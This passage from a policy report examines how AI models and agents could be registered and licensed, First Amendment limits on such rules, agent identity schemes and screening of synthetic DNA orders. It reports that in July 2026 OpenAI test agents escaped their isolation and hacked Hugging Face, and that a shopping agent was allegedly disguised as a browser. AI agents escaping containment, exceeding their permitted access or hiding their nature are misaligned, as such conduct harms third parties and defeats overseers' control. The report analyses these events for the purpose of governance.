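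American thresholds can miss open models too. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, V3's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in New York's RAISE Act. The Act also leaves a gap for modified copies. It counts a model's original training along with any later fine-tuning, but it covers a developer only if that developer used, or intends to use, the required compute. Someone who downloads a very large model, removes its safeguards with a little extra training and publishes the result would apparently have no duty to register.

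Some American companies already use Chinese open models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Nobody can recall the released weights, but a legal duty on commercial buyers could still influence a company like Airbnb, because it has revenue to lose and can keep records of the models it uses. The government could also ban unregistered models from federal contract work, which would in effect make contractors check their own software.

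Someone who downloads a model to write malware, however, has no contract to lose and no customers who would ask for a registration number. When a model's weights are open, a register therefore has some power over ordinary businesses but very little over the people most likely to cause deliberate harm.

Governments could also impose a duty on the websites that host weights, as China does with app stores. That would make unregistered models harder to find and would catch careless users. But weights are files, which people can share through the peer-to-peer software that Zittrain described.

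A refusal can stop an open model only before the developer publishes it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by treating the release of weights as a substantial change that calls for a new risk assessment. The developer would still decide whether to publish, unless the Secretary issued an emergency order in time. An American rule requiring approval before publication would be stronger, but it would bind only developers whom American courts can reach. If it delayed American open models while Chinese ones remained free to download, more businesses would probably choose the Chinese ones.

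### The free speech objection

American courts distrust any rule that makes people ask permission before they publish. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that an approval system for AI models could survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In their view, the amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads and which only instruct a machine.

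Mark and Scher rely partly on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A federal appeals court protected the program's source code, the version that people write and read. Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, the version that runs on a machine. The comparison is reasonable, but the case settles little because the court did not need to rule on object code and later withdrew its opinion. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. A judge might also see a chatbot's answers as speech that the public has a right to hear.

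If a court treated a model's release as speech, a licensing system would generally need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and the government would bear the burden of proof. Rules aimed at particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, would face a stricter test. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even through training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Officials could make a similar argument about biological weapons, but restrictions based on a general fear of losing control of AI would probably be harder to defend.

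Registration is less vulnerable to legal challenge because it doesn't make anyone wait for approval. In 2000 another appeals court upheld a rule that sellers of an automated trading program had to register with the CFTC, partly because customers were supposed to follow the program's signals mechanically. Hadfield's off-switch is closer to a licence, since a suspension would stop a developer from distributing its model, and it would probably need the same safeguards as a licence. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act include several of these safeguards, including a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order and an appeal to the courts.

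Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could require approval, and that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Hoover also lacked the legal authority he needed to regulate radio. Slow rulemaking is harder to solve, because a law detailed enough to satisfy a court may soon be out of date.

### Protection of incumbents and political refusals

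Requiring approval would also favour large companies. They can afford lawyers and testing staff, and they can keep selling older models while they wait, whereas a start-up with a single product earns nothing until officials approve it. A disclosure register costs companies much less than approval if they have to report only what a careful developer already knows. New York's revenue limit exempts small companies even from disclosure, including any that have a dangerous model.

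A duty on buyers could help incumbents, because a purchasing manager who faces a penalty for using an unregistered model may deal only with two or three well-known developers. Banks have similarly dropped whole industries to avoid the cost of checking them. A free public database that shows clearly whether each model is registered would reduce this risk. New York's list covers companies rather than individual models, so it doesn't provide this information.

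Officials might also refuse to approve models for political reasons. China's test questions are openly political, and Mark and Scher describe how DeepSeek's R1 model suggests changing the subject when a user requests criticism of the Communist Party. American officials have also favoured some speakers, as when the radio commission preferred commercial stations to "propaganda stations".

Hadfield's register limits this danger by setting no standards for entry. The FRONTIER Act limits it with short orders and court review, and forbids other federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means. But the Act has verifiers judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No one has a reliable way to measure either, so two honest verifiers could disagree, and a biased one would be hard to catch.

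### Models used only inside a company

A duty on buyers doesn't cover models that developers never sell. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

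Disclosure rules can cover internal models if lawmakers write them that way. New York's registration duty applies to developing and operating a model as well as releasing one, and its confidential risk summaries specifically cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the ability to cover internal models as one of the main advantages of regulating companies, since internal risks often depend on a company's security and staff as much as on any one model.

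Officials would still rely heavily on the developer's own account. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could ask for unredacted records at any time, though only at the largest companies, and California protects employees who report dangers. Both measures would help with problems that build up over weeks, but they would help much less in a case like the one in July, where the agents could do the damage before anyone outside the company knew the test was running.

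## Identity checks for AI agents and screening of DNA orders

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without asking anyone. But to do much in the economy, an agent that uses the model needs others to deal with it, such as a bank to open an account or a supplier to accept an order. Similarly, a model can design a virus, but somebody has to make the DNA. Lawmakers can require banks, suppliers and DNA makers to check who they are dealing with, and these checks work the same way whether the model is open or closed. They don't protect against an agent that breaks in instead of asking, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

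### Hadfield's register of agents

Hadfield's case for registering AI agents starts with lawsuits. Anyone who sues a company needs to know where to deliver the legal papers. American states make companies register an address and name a representative who will accept the papers, so nobody has to track down the shareholders. AI agents have no such registration. Hadfield gives the example of an agent given $100,000 and told to make $1 million selling goods online within a few months. It might sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and hire people, and its suppliers and workers might not know who had started it.

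In the simplest version of the proposal, the law makes either the user or the developer responsible for an agent, and a public register links the agent to that person or company. Hadfield thinks legislatures may eventually go further and make agents legal persons, which could own property and be sued in their own names. Such agents would need assets or insurance to pay any damages. Private registers can settle disputes among their members, but a person harmed by an agent may not be a member.

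As with models, businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so revoking the registration would work as an off-switch. Officials could revoke it if the agent broke the law or its training did not meet official standards.

Registering agents like companies also has a weakness. Many American states register a company without asking who owns it, and software is even easier to replace than a shell company. A person whose agent lost its registration could register a copy under a new name the same day. Revocation would therefore have to apply to the accountable person as well as the agent.

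### What counts as one agent

A single model can run thousands of sessions at once, so whoever sets up a register has to define what it counts. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each instance of a system, such as one chat session, have its own ID. Counterparties could use it to look up information such as safety certifications. They think IDs are most justified where a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers that link each action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes that agents trade under the registration of a new kind of legal entity, the A-corp.

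Whether IDs are tied to sessions or to A-corps determines what officials can switch off. If they cancel a session's ID, its user can start another session within seconds, whereas cancelling an A-corp's registration cuts off every agent under it, including any that did nothing wrong. Session IDs are better suited to working out afterwards what happened.

Payment companies have started their own identity checks for agents without waiting for a law. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, which registers and verifies agents before they can make payments. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests to a shop with a cryptographic key so that the shop can confirm Visa has approved it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent also signs its requests to websites. But an agent can pay without any of these by typing an ordinary card number into a checkout page.

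### An unregistered agent goes shopping

Suppose someone runs an agent on an open-weight model and tells it to set up a small trading business without revealing who is behind it. The table shows how far the agent would get in the United States.

| Step | Under existing law | If businesses had to check registration |
|---|---|---|
| Open a bank account | Fails, because the bank must verify a customer's identity | Fails |
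| Pay a supplier with a borrowed card | Usually works | Fails only if the supplier or card network recognises it as an agent |
| Pay a supplier in cryptocurrency | Works if the supplier accepts it | Fails only if the supplier checks |
| Sign a supply contract | Works | Fails if the supplier checks |

A stolen or borrowed identity might get the agent past the bank's check, as it would a human fraudster.

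The contract is the least protected step. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The contract can bind the person who used the software, but an unpaid supplier still has to find that person. Hadfield's register would help the supplier do that, but it would need suppliers to give up sales to unregistered agents, which they are more likely to do if they face a penalty.

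### Anonymity, small users and borrowed accounts

*How to Count AIs* proposes no new checks on people who act for themselves. An agent's credential would name its A-corp. Investigators could later find out who was behind the A-corp, but a shop dealing with the agent ordinarily would not. Number plates keep drivers' names private in much the same way.

It is harder to exempt people from identity checks meant for AI agents. A shop that can't tell people from agents must either trust customers who say they are human or make everyone prove it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recognises part of this difficulty, noting that a business can easily demand an ID if it deals only with agents or gives them a separate channel, but may struggle if agents and other customers use the same one. The paper adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. A permanent ID would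 also let shops combine their records of what one person's agent had bought.

A large developer could register agents for millions of customers at little cost per customer, while someone running an open model at home would have to do the paperwork alone. Lawmakers could exempt small purchases, but a determined user could then avoid the check by making many of them, as methamphetamine producers did with cold medicine.

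Many agents will use a human's account. A supplier paid from a real person's account still knows whom to sue, so someone can be held accountable. But officials lose the ability to shut off the agent, since the supplier sees only a human customer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this in November 2025, alleging that it had disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. If that view prevails, a register of agents will mostly cover those whose users choose to declare them.

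### How DNA companies screen orders

Laboratories have bought synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers for decades. The customer sends a sequence of letters, each standing for a nucleotide, one of DNA's building blocks, and the company makes and ships the molecule. A company can screen both the sequence and the customer. Sequence screening compares the order with known pathogens and toxins, and staff usually review any match. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have good reason to order DNA that the company should not send to an unknown buyer.

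IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a comparison of more than 200 possible control points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, in which synthetic DNA looked the most promising. One reason is that a DNA order is evidence of what the buyer may be doing, whereas a bank sees only payments and a cloud company may see little more than how many chip-hours a customer uses.

Definitions have caused trouble here too. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined that virus to include any virus with more than 85% of its gene sequence. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, this definition arguably covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed checking orders automatically against a preselected list of worrying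 sequences, which they would keep updating. This was faster and cheaper than having experts review the closest match in a public database, but less thorough, and the companies dropped the plan within months. Chemists largely made lists of drug precursors obsolete, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that AI design tools could quickly make list-based rules obsolete too.

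### How many providers screen

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. This share, less than 10%, is a minimum because some companies may screen without saying so. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which argues for compulsory screening, cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. The two figures are compatible if the companies that screen are much larger than the rest.

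IFP's model of how offenders might respond suggests that raising coverage from 10% to 20% of companies achieves almost nothing. The benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60%, and IFP sets a target of 80%. The evader's arithmetic had the same kind of threshold, where buyers' checks had no effect until enough buyers made them. The exact percentages depend on assumptions about offenders' behavior, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

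Voluntary screening has not reached that level in two decades because companies that screen pay for it, while the benefit goes to the public. Competitors that don't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. Zakaria and colleagues add that many companies in poorer countries have never faced a screening rule, so those that don't screen don't necessarily object to it.

### The American framework and its replacement

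The US government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) was to require anyone with a federal life sciences grant to buy from suppliers that screened. The first stage was due on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and to extend screening to research without federal funding.

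The replacement for the old framework came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. Under the old framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the organisations that screen sequences, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must have every order of 50 or more nucleotides screened, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

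A grant holder that violates the U.S. DNA screening policy can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* These penalties are much heavier than New York's $1,000 a day for an unregistered AI developer. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their staff buy.

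The public list lets buyers check suppliers, as a register meant to be consulted should. IFP objects to such lists because part of the deterrent comes from uncertainty about which companies screen. Both arguments are sound, but a duty to buy from approved suppliers can hardly work if buyers can't find out which suppliers are approved. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of the conflict.

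The policy falls short of the order's aim because it applies only to recipients of federal money. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and a supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the policy. The requirements take full effect in October 2027, if NIST has the staff and money to carry them out. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but says that NIST's funding is uncertain.

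### Bills in Congress, Britain and the European Union

Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close the funding gap. Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. It would require every company that sells to American customers to screen DNA orders, with audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Large manufacturers support legislation, partly because it would also apply to competitors that undercut their prices.

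Britain published guidance on screening DNA orders in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. The government has since named making it compulsory as a priority. IFP cites an estimate that compulsory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent and a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefit is much less certain than the cost because it depends on the chance of preventing a pandemic.

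The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, saying that national laws differed and some countries had none. Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

By IFP's count, about 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% are in China and 11% are in the EU. American and European laws that applied only to local companies would reach little more than a third of them. A rule for everyone who sells to Americans would reach more of them, because American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world market. American funding rules already have some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers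 wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Peer-to-peer software similarly removed the middlemen from file sharing. The November policy requires new synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

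Machines already in laboratories are a larger problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted by 王, notes that the policy covers only new ones. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but doesn't require them to. Old machines will eventually wear out, so the gap should shrink if buyers can't easily get replacements without controls. The government would have found it easier to attach conditions before the sale, as with the AI chips already in foreign data centres.

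### What the checks cost small users

Screening a sequence is cheap, and free software exists. Checking customers costs more because staff may have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. A study cited by IFP put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. If a new customer's first order was $50, the human check would cost more than a quarter of the order's price.

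This affects small suppliers most, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench large ones. The rules may also hurt small customers. Zakaria and colleagues suggest basic checks such as an institutional email address and affiliation, which an independent researcher may not have. Some suppliers will probably turn such people away too readily, as banks do. Letting independent researchers prove their identity and purpose once, for all suppliers, would reduce the problem.

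### Agents and DNA orders on the six premises

| Premise | AI agents | Synthetic DNA in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | No public register yet; banks and card networks can refuse | Suppliers can refuse orders; officials can keep suppliers off the approved list |
| Placement | Millions of businesses, with banks and card networks the easiest to supervise | A few hundred companies, but benchtop machines bypass them |
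| Coverage | Hard to tell an agent from a person or ordinary software | Most orders are easy to classify; new designs are harder |
| Cost of exclusion | Low while agents can use human accounts | High for gene-length DNA, which is hard to make at home |
| Duty to check | Banks check customers, but few others must | Only federally funded buyers must use approved suppliers |
| Gatekeeper incentives | Sellers want the sale | Suppliers bear the cost and the public gets the benefit |

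DNA screening is a stronger control than identity checks for AI agents, mainly because an offender who needs gene-length DNA has few places to get it. Its main weakness is the limited legal duty to screen orders, which Congress could extend with a single law. An agent register would need both a law and a reliable way for businesses to recognise agents that don't declare themselves.

A narrower duty would avoid much of that difficulty. Governments could require an accountable person behind every order for a few dangerous goods and services, whether a human or an agent places it. DNA suppliers that verify their customers already do something close to this. An agent that orders DNA without a verified customer behind it should fail the check even if the supplier doesn't realise it is dealing with software.
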